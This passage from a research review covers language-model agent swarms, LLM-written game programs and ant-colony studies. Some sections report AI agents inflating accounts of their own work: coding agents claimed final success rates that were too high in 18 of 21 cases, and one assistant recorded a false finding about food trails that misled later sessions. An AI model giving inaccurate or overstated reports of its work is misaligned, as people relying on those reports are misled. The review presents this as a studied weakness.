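| No communication | 7.00 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 11.7% |
| Plain messages | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14.3% |
| Hand-written rule with expiring signals | 6.19 | 2.33 | 1.50 | 15.0% |
| Waggle | 8.23 | 4.33 | 4.20 | 58.2% |

In Foraging, agents in the largest group that exchanged plain messages collected less than a third as much food as agents that sent nothing. Plain messages also did worse with 16 agents (1.03 against 1.31) and with 32 (0.53 against 0.89). In Synchronization, they did better than silence at all three group sizes. Plain messages therefore helped when everyone had to agree on something but hurt when each agent could do useful work alone.

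Zou and colleagues attribute the harm to reports that are redundant, conflicting or out of date by the time others act on them. Message counts from smaller runs fit this explanation. With eight agents in Foraging, the plain-message group delivered about 341 messages per run and the Waggle group about 57. Waggle's fixed program blocked most repeats and let through only about a quarter of the signals the model proposed.

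Waggle's advantage in Foraging is less impressive in absolute terms. Sixty-four agents delivered 4.33 pieces of food per run, compared with 3.80 for eight agents in separate runs. With eight agents, the hand-written rule scored 3.70, so the trained model added almost nothing. Agents working alone also achieved most of the score. On a combined scale for Pursuit and Foraging with 64 agents, agents that used only their own observations scored 0.94, compared with 1.13 for Waggle.

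The Silo-Bench result is stronger evidence of useful communication, because no agent there has all the data. The exact figure is uncertain. With 64 agents, Waggle solved 68.5 per cent of the tasks in a second batch of runs, up from 58.2 per cent in the first, although the hand-written rule's score hardly changed. The unchanged model solved 56.8 per cent with 128 agents in the second batch. Task difficulty mattered more than the number of agents. On the hardest third of the tasks, Waggle's success rate fell from 76.6 per cent with 16 agents to 17.1 per cent with 64.

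To test the individual mechanisms, Zou and colleagues introduced evidence that contradicted what the agents had already committed to. With the full system, agents recovered in 36 of 40 cases. When signals no longer weakened with time, they recovered in 33 but took about four rounds longer. Without reversible commitments they recovered in none, which was inevitable because the researchers counted a recovery only if agents reopened the old commitment and formed a new one.

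### A model at three decision points

Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, took a different approach in May 2026. They kept an existing controller for simulated foraging robots, the central-place foraging algorithm, and called a language model only when a robot had to decide where to go next. The algorithm handles movement, sensing and collecting. It also stores virtual pheromone, as a list of promising places that robots can consult at the collection zone. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, takes over at three points:

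1. A robot has just delivered food. The model sends it back to where it last found food, to a place on the shared list, or off to search somewhere new.
2. A robot has returned without food. The model chooses from the same three options.
3. A robot has searched for 60 seconds without success. The model tells it to continue or to go back for information, and decides again every 30 seconds.

In one example, a robot had just found food at a spot with plenty more nearby, and the shared list was empty. The model sent the robot back to the same spot. Each robot makes its own requests, and the copies of the model do not communicate, so any cooperation goes through the shared list.

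Li and colleagues tried 36 configurations, combining four team sizes (4 to 10 robots), three arena sizes and three ways of arranging the food. They ran each configuration ten times for 20 simulated minutes. The robots with the language model collected more food than those using the standard algorithm in 33 configurations, by 70 per cent on average. The gain was 142 per cent when the food was in clusters and 19 per cent when it was scattered at random, where going back to a good spot helps little. The standard algorithm led by at most 7 per cent in the other three configurations, all with scattered food in the largest arena.

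The comparison favours the language model in one respect. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to tune the standard algorithm's seven parameters for six robots, one arena and one arrangement of food, then kept the same values in all 36 configurations. They explain that tuning took 600 hours of simulated time and would have taken about 21,600 hours for all of them. That is a fair practical reason, but the 70 per cent gain is over a controller working mostly outside the conditions it was tuned for.

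The new controller also had options that the old one lacked, such as sending a robot that had given up a search back to where it last found food. In the standard algorithm, the robot forgets that location. With clustered food, this option alone might explain much of the gain. Replacing the model at the same three points with a simple rule, such as returning to the last site if it was rich, would show how much the model's judgement contributed.

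### Longer games, strangers and private agents

More recent tests put language models in situations that foraging benchmarks leave out. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ALEM, a long open-world game modelled on the survival game Craftax. Each game has newly generated tasks, agents can communicate and partly specialise, and researchers can adjust how much the tasks depend on coordination. The language models tested averaged only about 6 per cent of the normalised score. Poor planning by individual agents can also cause a low score, so varying the need for coordination is more useful for diagnosing failures than the average score.

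In most of the swarms described so far, all the agents in a group ran the same model or the same rules. Agents that have never met have no agreed choice to rely on. Suppose two agents score only if they choose the same one of eight meeting places, seven worth 1 point and one worth 0.8. Agents that have practised together can settle on any of the seven and score 1 every time. Two strangers choosing at random among the seven would match one time in seven and average 0.14 points. Both should instead choose the eighth, which they can identify by its different value, and score 0.8.

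In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested independently developed agents in minimal games that isolate difficulties of this kind. They found that frontier models struggled even in these games, mainly because the models understood the coordination problem poorly and reasoned badly about their partners' beliefs. The models also made poor use of the meanings of words, which even unfamiliar partners have in common.

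According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), also from November, Hayler and colleagues had used models that were already a generation or more old, such as GPT-5.2. In the newer study, coding agents, which can write programs as well as text, achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, after practising only with copies of themselves. They also did well with partners from other model families and in new kitchen layouts. The two studies used different games and ways of playing, so newer models may explain only part of the difference in results.

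Copies of one model can have the opposite problem of choosing too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves among options to complete as many of eight jobs as possible. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs without any extra information, 7.25 when each agent received a different private number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number.

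This November 2026 experiment is unusually well controlled, because the two versions with numbers used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers assigned those prompts to groups. The agents asked for one of the resources about equally often in both versions (158 and 160 times out of 216), so the improvement came from variety within each group. SWARM's ants also used their ID numbers to create this variety. Numbers didn't work for every model, as agents running Haiku always chose the same resource, whatever their number.

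*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing decentralised and central control. In four simulated environments, either each user had a separate agent or one coordinator served all users. Separate agents often did worse. Some participated less over time, some left work unfinished, and some requests never reached the relevant agent or failed to influence it. The size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model and the environment. A team leader or extra guidance could restore the lost performance.

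The separate agents in these late-2026 results each had only part of the information and had their own user's interests to consider, so the results do not show that decentralisation itself is always worse. Ants in a colony game share one score, so they face only the first handicap.

### Wording, group size and cost

Failures are hard to interpret because they may be due to the prompt's wording. The first version of the ant prompt could have led a researcher to conclude that GPT-4o was unable to forage, but with the ninth version it matched the rule-based colony. SwarmBench gave all 13 models the same prompt, and some might have done better with another. Its scores also date from May 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

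Successful results also need careful interpretation. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues revised their prompt until the ants behaved consistently with the NetLogo model, so it is not surprising that both colonies then collected similar amounts of food. Testing the finished prompt on a new map, with food in other places, would show whether it works for foraging in general or only on the original map.

The groups are mostly small, and ten ants may be too few to maintain a trail to a distant pile. The researchers did not run either colony without pheromone, so the 85 units are not proof that the ants helped one another. The prompt also ordered the ants to leave marks, so the experiment did not test whether models will use a shared store without such an instruction.

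The number of model requests and the time they take help explain why the groups are small. Li and colleagues made 53,189 requests in 360 runs, or about 150 per run, because each robot consulted the model only about once a minute. A request took 6.6 seconds on average. In SWARM, 200 ants play for 2,000 ticks, so consulting a model for every ant in every tick would take 400,000 requests per map. Even if the requests for all 200 ants ran in parallel, each map would take about three hours and 40 minutes at that speed, and the contest used 120 maps. If a model instead writes the ants' program beforehand, the program can run without further requests.

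## Language models as writers of game-playing programs

A language model can write a game-playing program in advance. The program chooses every move, and between games the model may read a record of play and revise the code. Over many games, this is much cheaper than having the model play. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), models played chess and other games directly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about 31 cents per turn, so 40 moves in a chess game would cost about $12. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), the same model wrote programs for a small dungeon game at an average of $14.85 per session, a one-off cost however many games the programs then play.

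### Fifteen rounds of editing

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, which they published in November 2025 and have since revised, set up tournaments between models that work this way. Each model has its own folder of code, and each of a tournament's 15 rounds has three steps:

1. Both models edit their programs. Each has up to 30 turns, and in each turn it writes a short thought and one command for the computer to run.
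2. The two programs play each other, often hundreds of times.
3. The system copies the results and game logs into both folders.

The models cannot see each other's code, and they carry nothing over from one round to the next except the files in their folders. A model therefore has to write a note to keep a record of why it lost. The prompt suggests analysing the logs and testing changes, but it does not recommend a strategy.

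Eight models played in six arenas: Core War, Halite, poker, the survival game BattleSnake, the tank game RoboCode and the robot battle RobotRumble. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1389, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Claude Sonnet 4 was fourth with 1223. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29-point lead over GPT-5 corresponds to an expected score of only 0.54, and the rankings changed from game to game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead in Core War but fourth in poker, and o3 led in Halite.

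Models rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65 per cent and 26 per cent. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15 per cent of the time, and every other model won it less than 10 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models cannot reconsider a failing strategy.

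Some of the drop would appear even without that failing, because most losses occur in the harder tournaments. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of winning each round in half of its tournaments and a 47 per cent chance in the other half. It wins 71 per cent of rounds overall. But 53 of every 58 losses come from the harder half, so it wins only about 51 per cent of rounds that follow a loss, even though its play has not changed. A fairer test would compare rounds after a loss with other rounds against the same opponent.

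The records of the editing sessions are better evidence of poor diagnosis. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label them, and its labels matched the majority of three human readers in 88 to 94 per cent of a sample of 100. Every model except the two Claude models made edits unsupported by the logs or tests in more than 65 per cent of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in 17 per cent of rounds, and in 46 per cent of BattleSnake rounds. Models often read the opening lines of one log, stopped before the deciding moment, and settled on a cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 tested their changes in only about one round in five.

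Careful diagnosis did not decide the ranking among these models, since o3 came third overall although its edits were unsupported in almost 80 per cent of rounds. Access to more information did not decide it either. In an extra set of Core War tournaments, three models could read the opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 did so in 13 per cent of rounds and won 75 per cent of its rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in almost every round and won 53 per cent.

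### The ladder of human programs

For the revised paper, Yang and colleagues also tested models against human-written programs. They collected 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, played every program against every other, and ranked them from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the weakest program's code and faces the human programs in that order, with seven rounds against each. To move up, it has to win the last round and a majority of the seven, according to the paper's main text, or the last round and only three in total, according to its appendix. The model keeps its code as it climbs, and the first failure ends the run. The table gives each model's best result from five runs, next to its Elo rating from the tournaments between models.

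| Model | RobotRumble Elo | Highest human program beaten, of 58 | Core War Elo | Highest human program beaten, of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

GPT-5 mini beat every human program except the strongest in RobotRumble and all but the top four in Core War. Yang and colleagues describe the ladder rankings as broadly consistent with the main leaderboard, but for these four models the ladder order is closer to the reverse of the leaderboard order. GPT-5 mini, for example, had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed the Core War ladder furthest.

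The ladder and the tournaments probably reward different things. On the ladder, a model can adjust its program to one opponent that never changes, whereas in the tournaments the opponent changes too. Failing to get past a single opponent also ends a ladder run, so a model with a 99 per cent chance of getting past each one would finish the Core War ladder in only about 7 per cent of runs. Most runs ended because the model lost the final round against an opponent, not because it lost most of the seven. Reaching rank 57 therefore does not mean that one fixed program would come second in an open contest.

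The ladder also seems to contradict the paper's abstract, which states that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. The introduction refers to only one model and one program. According to an online summary of *CodeClash*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won none of 150 rounds against one strong human-written RobotRumble bot. Both results can be true, since 15 programs on the RobotRumble ladder rank above the best one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat. The abstract's wording is too broad, because the models beat many human-written programs on the ladder.

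### What newer models can write

The public CodeClash leaderboard still lists only the eight models from 2025. Huang and Xiao tested newer models in September 2026 with a different method. They gave a coding agent a description of a game, a way to play it and an empty file. The agent worked alone in a single session, with no example code and no stated deadline. The researchers saved every version of its program and later ran them all on maps or random seeds that the agent had never seen.

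On the hardest difficulty of *StarCraft II*, where the built-in opponent cheats, no program by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won a game. GPT-6 Astra's three programs played 16 games each and won 16, 5 and 12. In the strategy game *Civilization*, its three programs won all 48 of their games against a single built-in opponent at normal difficulty. These results do not directly show how current models compare with the best human entrants, because the opponents were built into the games rather than written by expert contestants. They do make CodeClash's 2025 scores a poor guide to what models can write now.

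Much of the models' success came from experimenting with the game. When models had to write the dungeon program in one attempt, without playing, none cleared more than 27 per cent of test dungeons on average. Access to the game added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

In one *Civilization* session, five new settlers each vanished a turn after the program built them. The agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which did not help. The agent then learned from the game's log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It changed the building rule, replayed the same seed and confirmed that a settler survived. The agent had diagnosed this fault correctly, but the finished program won only 2 of its 16 games.

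Agents were weaker at checking their finished programs. In 65 of the 91 dungeon sessions that agents ended themselves, the last check of the program used only seeds the agent had already used. Of the 21 claims agents made about their programs' final success rates, 18 were too high. Huang and Xiao tested whether fresher evidence would help by pausing sessions and continuing each one twice, once with the old test games and once with new ones. With Claude Fable 5, the new games led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear gain; one was already close to a perfect score, and the other often did not use the test games at all.

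### Assistants that did not look at the ants

Hall of Dreams' account of its SWARM entry shows the same weakness in an ant-colony contest. The entrant ran several sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code side by side, along with Google's Gemini and later OpenAI's Codex. Some sessions researched earlier contests or built a local copy of the scorer, and others tried out ideas. A shared file recorded every experiment so that no session would repeat another's failures. Progress was quick at first, and the first program the entrant submitted, about ten hours in, ranked 16th out of 2,305.

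A mistaken conclusion in the shared file then held the work back. After four attempts at food trails, Claude had reported that they could not work because ants sense only the next cell, and this went into the file as a finding. Faulty code had caused the failures. In one later attempt, the new code overwrote a register, so the ants laid no trail and could no longer follow walls. Codex attributed the 200-point drop to ants crowding onto the trail. When the entrant pointed out that no ant was following the trails, Codex offered another theory.

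The entrant had already given the assistants standing instructions to look at the ants' behaviour before forming a theory, but Codex found the fault only after the entrant told it to trace individual ants step by step. Repairing the trails brought the score to 622, but by then the entrant no longer trusted anything in the file.

It is hard to say how much the assistants contributed, because this is one person's account, written afterwards, and nobody ran the same project without them. cristoper's handwritten program came within 52 points of Hall of Dreams' final entry.

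The friend who came 117th had hoped to evolve the ants' program by genetic programming. He spent three days building a simulator about 100 times as fast as the contest's own, but was then too worn out to make much use of it. The simulator could test large numbers of constants and strip out unnecessary instructions, but it needed a working strategy to start from. Hall of Dreams concludes that genetic programming was not viable in a game where efficient code mattered so much. His result is weak evidence for that, since it reflects how he spent his time as much as the method. The difficulty is real, though, because a random change to a tightly packed assembly program usually breaks it.

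### Breeding Core War programs

A language model can propose changes that are more likely to leave a program working. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used one to breed Core War programs, which players call warriors. The name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The method works like this:

1. Start with one warrior, written by a person or a model.
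2. Fill a grid with candidate warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they reach. Each cell of the grid keeps only its best warrior.
3. Pick a warrior from the grid at random and have the language model change it in a way that might improve it.
4. Run the changed warrior in the same memory as all earlier champions. If it does better than the warrior in its cell, it takes over the cell.
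5. After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, make the best warrior the new champion, add it to the opponents and go back to step 2.

The grid preserves unusual warriors that are still weak but may lead to stronger ones. Keeping all old champions as opponents guards against cycles like the one in Axelrod's tournament.

In Digital Red Queen, the model's prompt contains a short manual and the code of a warrior, but nothing about how the warrior's battles went. Battle results determine which changes are kept. Unlike CodeClash, Digital Red Queen therefore does not test whether a model can diagnose a program's failures from its battles.

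Breeding for a single round against one fixed opponent produced specialists. For 283 of the 294 human-written warriors, at least one specialist won or drew, but a single specialist beat only about 28 per cent of the 294. With more rounds, the new champions became stronger against human warriors that had played no part in the breeding. Champions from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the independent evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

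The design partly explains why each run settles down. The second champion makes up half of the opposition but the twentieth only a twentieth, so the task changes less and less. This does not explain why separate runs arrive at similar behaviour. One all-round strategy may be the best answer to a varied field, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, but the language model's own tendencies could also push all the runs the same way. Repeating the experiment with several models would help to separate the two explanations.

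Simulation is still needed to measure a warrior's general strength. A statistical model that Kumar and colleagues built to predict this strength from code alone explained only 46 per cent of the variation.

### Entries in Planet Wars and MicroRTS

In *LLaMEA-Agent* (2025), Niki van Stein of Leiden University used a similar method for Planet Wars. A language model wrote a population of Python programs, which played a tournament under varied game settings. The model then revised the best ones, and the process repeated until the budget ran out.

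The result, GalacticArmada, sends a fifth of the ships on nearby planets to reinforce its strongest planet. It estimates how hard a target will be to take by adding the ships already there to those the planet will produce before the fleet arrives. GalacticArmada won all 2,000 of its games against two simple test programs, so those games could not show where it was weak. It won 66 per cent of its games against other programs bred in the same way. According to van Stein, it spends too long gathering ships when it should be expanding, and it sometimes underestimates distant threats.

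GalacticArmada came third in the 2025 contest, behind TeamTitansV3 and NanaBoshi, according to Planet Wars RTS. In June 2026 Lucas invited more such entries for that summer's contest and said that these systems still benefit from "driver skill", meaning a person who knows how to get the best out of them. So far, breeding with a language model has produced a competitive Planet Wars program but not a winning one, though few people have tried it there and GalacticArmada dates from August 2025, before the current models.

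The MicroRTS LLM Competition, part of the same 2026 conference, scores each model from 0 to 100 for its games against six fixed opponents on two map sizes. One opponent acts largely at random, and three others appear from their names to rush the enemy with one type of unit. The published format does not specify whether a model writes a program in advance or chooses moves during the game, so the score may not measure programming. In LLM Skirmish (2026), by contrast, models write code that commands units in a strategy game, and they can revise it between the five rounds of a tournament.

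### One author for many units

The programs that models wrote for these games show how well a model can turn a game's rules into working code and, if it sees the logs, how well it can work out why the code lost. They provide little evidence about coordination between models, because no language model acts during play. In CodeClash the only other model is the opponent. A program for BattleSnake, poker or RoboCode controls a single player, and in Planet Wars and *StarCraft II* one program commands the whole side. A Core War warrior can act as a colony of copies, but one author wrote the code for all of them before the battle.

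A game with decentralised control, such as SWARM, can also test whether a model can write local rules that make a colony coordinate. Hall of Dreams' repaired trails achieved this, with a lot of pressure from the entrant. This coordination reflects the design of the rules, as it did when people wrote ants for the ICFP contest. It does not show whether several models could coordinate if each controlled an ant.

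Several model sessions worked side by side on the SWARM program and coordinated by something close to stigmergy. Each session recorded its findings in a shared file, and later sessions acted on them. Nothing in the file weakened with time, so sessions kept avoiding the idea of food trails because of the false report about them, much as ants would keep returning to an empty pile if the trail to it were permanent. Two sessions also started their file names with the same number and mixed up two separate lines of work. But the entrant assigned the tasks and decided which version everyone built on, so the project was closer to central control.

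## Comparisons with real ants and robots

A simulated ant's senses, marks and nestmates work exactly as the rules specify. Biologists can check a simulated colony by running the same test on living ants, and engineers can check it by giving the same rules to robots.

### One ant or a whole colony

House-hunting ants are useful for comparing colonies with individuals because a single ant can also choose a nest. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues (2013) studied *Temnothorax rugatulus*, which prefers dark nests. They offered the ants one nest that was always dark and another whose light level they varied, so the difference between the two ranged from slight to obvious. In some trials a whole colony chose, and in others an isolated worker did.

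Lone ants and colonies both chose the darker nest site more often as the difference in darkness between sites grew. Colonies did better than lone ants when the sites were similar, but worse when the difference was obvious. *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013) reports that lone ants chose the darker nest 90 per cent of the time in the easiest trials, while colonies got no higher than 80 per cent.

Majority voting explains why colonies succeeded with similar sites, but not why they made mistakes in the easy trials. If 100 ants judged independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the majority would almost never be wrong. But most ants in a colony visit only one of the sites, whereas a lone ant usually visits both and compares them. Each recruit may also bring another ant, and Sasaki explained to Yong that ants at a bad site may reach a quorum without knowing that a much better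 site exists.

A simplified race, which is not the researchers' model, shows how the same feedback can both help and harm. Suppose two sites start with one advocate each, every advocate keeps recruiting more, and the first site to reach six advocates wins.

- If advocates of the better site recruit 1.2 times as fast, the first recruit joins the better site with a probability of 0.55, but that site wins the race 60 per cent of the time. Feedback has magnified a small difference.
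- If they recruit three times as fast, the better site wins 93 per cent of the time.
- If they recruit three times as fast but the poor site already has three advocates when the better site gets its first, the better site wins only 50 per cent of the time.

The order in which two sites are discovered can decide which one a colony chooses, but it does not affect the choice of a lone ant that has seen both.

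The researchers' model produced the same reversal. *Field study shows group decision making not always the best* (Yirka, 2013) reprints a figure from the study in which simulated colonies of 100 ants beat simulated individuals when the nests are similar but lose to them when the nests are very different.

The lone ant's advantage may be limited to choices between two sites. In an earlier experiment, isolated workers of the same species became much worse at avoiding poor nests when they had to choose among four good and four poor nests instead of one of each. Colonies did equally well in both cases, because each ant had to assess only a few of the nests. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reviews such results and adds that isolated ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time. To test whether many units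 are better than one, a contest designer would therefore have to vary both the difficulty of the choice and the number of options.

### Ants and people with the same awkward load

Comparing a group with an individual is usually difficult because they face different problems. For example, a colony can exhaust a food pile that a single ant could barely reduce. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, avoided this difficulty by building the same puzzle in several sizes.

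The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) compared how ants and people move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pushing the long end into the first slit looks right but doesn't work, and the load gets through only after a roundabout series of turns. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, about 3 millimetres long, and the researchers made the load smell of food so that the ants would try to take it home. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26.

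In some trials the people were not allowed to speak or gesture, and they wore masks and sunglasses. They could communicate only by pulling on the load's handles, much as the ants did. Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, the paper, quotes these results:

| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few solved the puzzle |
| About 7 ants | About half solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | All solved it eventually |
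| One person | About 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in groups, no speech or gestures | About 17% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in groups, free to talk | About 75% solved it in under 13 attempts |

The table's figures for people come from a limited number of attempts, while those for ants do not, so the two sets are not directly comparable. People did better than ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. In *The collective power of ants*, Feinerman told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants.

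Dreyer and colleagues simulated the ants with two rules. An ant that takes hold of the load first pulls towards the nest, then after about ten seconds starts pulling in whichever direction the load is already moving. This second tendency is stronger in larger groups. No simulated ant knows the load's shape or remembers what has failed. But when 80 ants are pulling, a few new arrivals cannot turn the load, so after hitting a wall it keeps its direction and slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. In a small group, each new pull changes the load's course, and it wanders back into dead ends. The large group's persistence therefore acts as a short-term memory. The simulated ants closely matched the real ones' performance.

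People who could not talk also followed the first movement. The early pullers in effect took a majority vote and the others joined in, so the group tended to try the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing each attempt. Giancotti quotes the paper as finding that these groups did slightly better than individuals, but the laboratory's own summary, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that they did as well as their average member and worse than their best one.

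The restriction was harder on the people than on the ants, because people normally cooperate by talking. The ants lost little, since they could still lay pheromone, which was practically useless in this puzzle anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence that ants cooperate better than people, though it is good evidence that a group can gain a skill its members lack.

### A threshold that the model and the ants share

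Load size determines how many ants can take hold, so researchers can vary group size by changing only the load. In *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021), the researchers tethered a load so that the ants could not bring it home. One to three ants moved it erratically, but groups of more than about five swung it back and forth like a pendulum. The simulation had predicted this kind of change, which occurred at about the same group size in the simulation and the experiment.

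A stronger test is to disturb the ants and check whether they react as the model predicts. An earlier model of crazy ants had predicted that a group near the border between disorder and order would respond most to a small push, which would let a single well-informed ant steer the load. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025), a robot took that ant's place, applying forces of about a thousandth of a newton to a load while the ants carried it. As the title reports, the response was greatest at the critical group size. A model that only described the motion of undisturbed loads would not necessarily have predicted this.

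The rules omit individual ants' sense of direction. Feinerman says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion carries a load past rocks, but ants relying on it alone would get stuck in dead ends, from which individuals with a sense of direction free the group. Ant species also use different rules to carry loads together. According to *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*, crazy ants follow a leader, whereas weaver ants combine many individual pulls, which may suit them better because they carry struggling prey.

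### Fitting a simulation to real ants

The simplest way to match a simulation to a real species is to convert its units into physical ones. In the simulated colonies of Shiraishi and colleagues, one cell represents 1.5 centimetres and one tick represents 3 seconds, so an ant that moves one cell per tick walks at 0.5 centimetres per second, as *Lasius japonicus* does. Pheromone evaporates at 1 per cent per tick, so it lasts 100 ticks, or 5 minutes, on average, which is consistent with measurements.

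Converting a real trail's decay time into a simulation's evaporation rate gives a value for only one species on one kind of ground. Shiraishi and colleagues cite an estimated lifetime of 47 minutes for the trails of *Lasius niger*. For pharaoh ants, they cite trail half-lives of 25 minutes on plastic and 8 minutes on paper. With 3-second ticks, these half-lives correspond to evaporation rates of about 0.14 and 0.43 per cent per tick, so the rate is about three times higher on paper than on plastic. They also had no measurement of how strongly the ants respond to pheromone, so they had to choose the response curve themselves.

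Crosscombe, Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Environment for the Neuroevolution of Ant Colony Dynamics*, start from a recording instead. They filmed *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a species without queens, for four hours in an arena 100 millimetres across and extracted the ants' positions. The learning task works as follows:

1. The program picks a real ant that moved a modest amount during a 30-second stretch, and puts a simulated ant at its starting point.
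2. At each step, the simulated ant receives 13 numbers. Five describe its own position, speed, direction and rate of turning, and eight describe how many ants are visible in different directions.
3. It moves forward or backward, or turns left or right.
4. It loses points according to the area A between its path and the real ant's path in that step.

The penalty is meant to rise from 0 for a perfect match towards 1 for a poor one, as A / √(1 + A²) does. The printed formula has 1 minus this quantity, which would reward straying. With the intended formula, an area of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.45, an area of 3 gives 0.95 and an area of 30 gives 1.00. A simulated ant that is far off course therefore gains almost nothing by getting somewhat closer. This slows the start of learning. Crosscombe and colleagues recommend designing better reward functions. The 2024 paper presents the environment as a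 tool and reports no trained ants.

Video does not show pheromone, so the simulated ants cannot sense it. Real ants walking in a line may be following the ants ahead or a pheromone trail, but a network without pheromone data will learn to follow other ants in either case. The network could even perform well without responding to neighbouring ants, because its inputs include the ant's position in the arena, and it might learn where ants tend to go.

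### The same pattern from another cause

A model can reproduce the shape of an ant trail while assuming the wrong cause, and fitting the model more closely to the same recording will not reveal the error. To find out which cue the ants follow, an experimenter has to remove one, for example by wiping the scent off the floor or taking away the ant in front.

Ants that have settled on a poor path or food source often stay with it when a better one appears. In the standard simulation, they stay because the old route has a strong pheromone mark. Atlas of Science's *The memories of individual ants can make the whole colony less flexible* describes an experiment in which colonies learned where to find slightly sweet water. The experimenters then removed all the chemicals, returned the weak solution to the same place and put very sweet water somewhere else. The ants still concentrated on the place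 they remembered. A simulation in which only the ground has a memory can therefore reproduce this behaviour with the wrong cause, at least in this case. Faster pheromone evaporation would not free a colony whose members remember the old site.

Nest choice has the same ambiguity. An earlier account of *Temnothorax albipennis* assumed that scouts hesitate before recruiting to a poor site and compare sites directly. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) reproduced the colony behaviour with a model in which scouts recruit to a site if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* points out that individual ants can compare sites, so a model that works without comparison does not prove that they don't. *The 2025 motile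 active matter roadmap* leaves open whether simple swarm models are too simple or are right because animals in a swarm do not use all their mental abilities.

### From a wooden road to robots

Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior in Ants, Physical Systems, and Robotic Swarms*, fitted the randomness in ants' movements rather than individual paths. They placed a wooden road on a busy trail of *Formica polyctena*, a wood ant, and filmed it from above. The road was 40 millimetres wide in one part and 20 in another. For each ant they calculated an energy E, half the square of its speed, and they described the spread of energies by this formula:

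p(E) = φ × (1/E₁) × e^(−E/E₁) + (1 − φ) × (1/E₂) × e^(−E/E₂)

The ants' energies follow a mixture of two exponential distributions, one for a slow group with average energy E₁ and one for a fast group with average energy E₂. Each distribution has many slow ants and progressively fewer faster ones. The slow group's share of the ants, φ, was larger on the narrow part of the road. The ants' turning rates also followed an exponential distribution, and fast ants varied their direction less than slow ones.

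Yin and colleagues compare the two groups to a liquid and a gas, whose molecules have energies that follow a similar law. This similarity is limited support for the comparison, because the exponential is the most random distribution of a positive quantity with a given average and can therefore appear wherever little except the average is fixed. Two groups fit the data better than one, but a formula with two extra adjustable parameters nearly always fits better.

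The robots moved at random speeds drawn from exponential distributions. Each robot sensed light with three photoresistors and did not communicate with the others. In one experiment, robots travelling in opposite directions passed one another on a narrow road. In another, robots pushed an object towards a light without being attached to it, moving fast in the bright area between the object and the light and slowly in the shadow behind the object. Larger groups moved the object farther and faster, without any robot doing more computation.

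The robots' randomness had the same form as the ants' but few of the same details. On the road, the robots had one speed group instead of two, and when moving the object they turned at random, whereas the ants turned less at high speed. The experiments therefore support the rule more as a way to control robots than as an explanation of ants. The robots also relied heavily on the light, which let each one detect, without communication, whether it was in front of the object or behind it, much as NetLogo's ants use a built-in nest scent to find their way home.

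### Robots that forage

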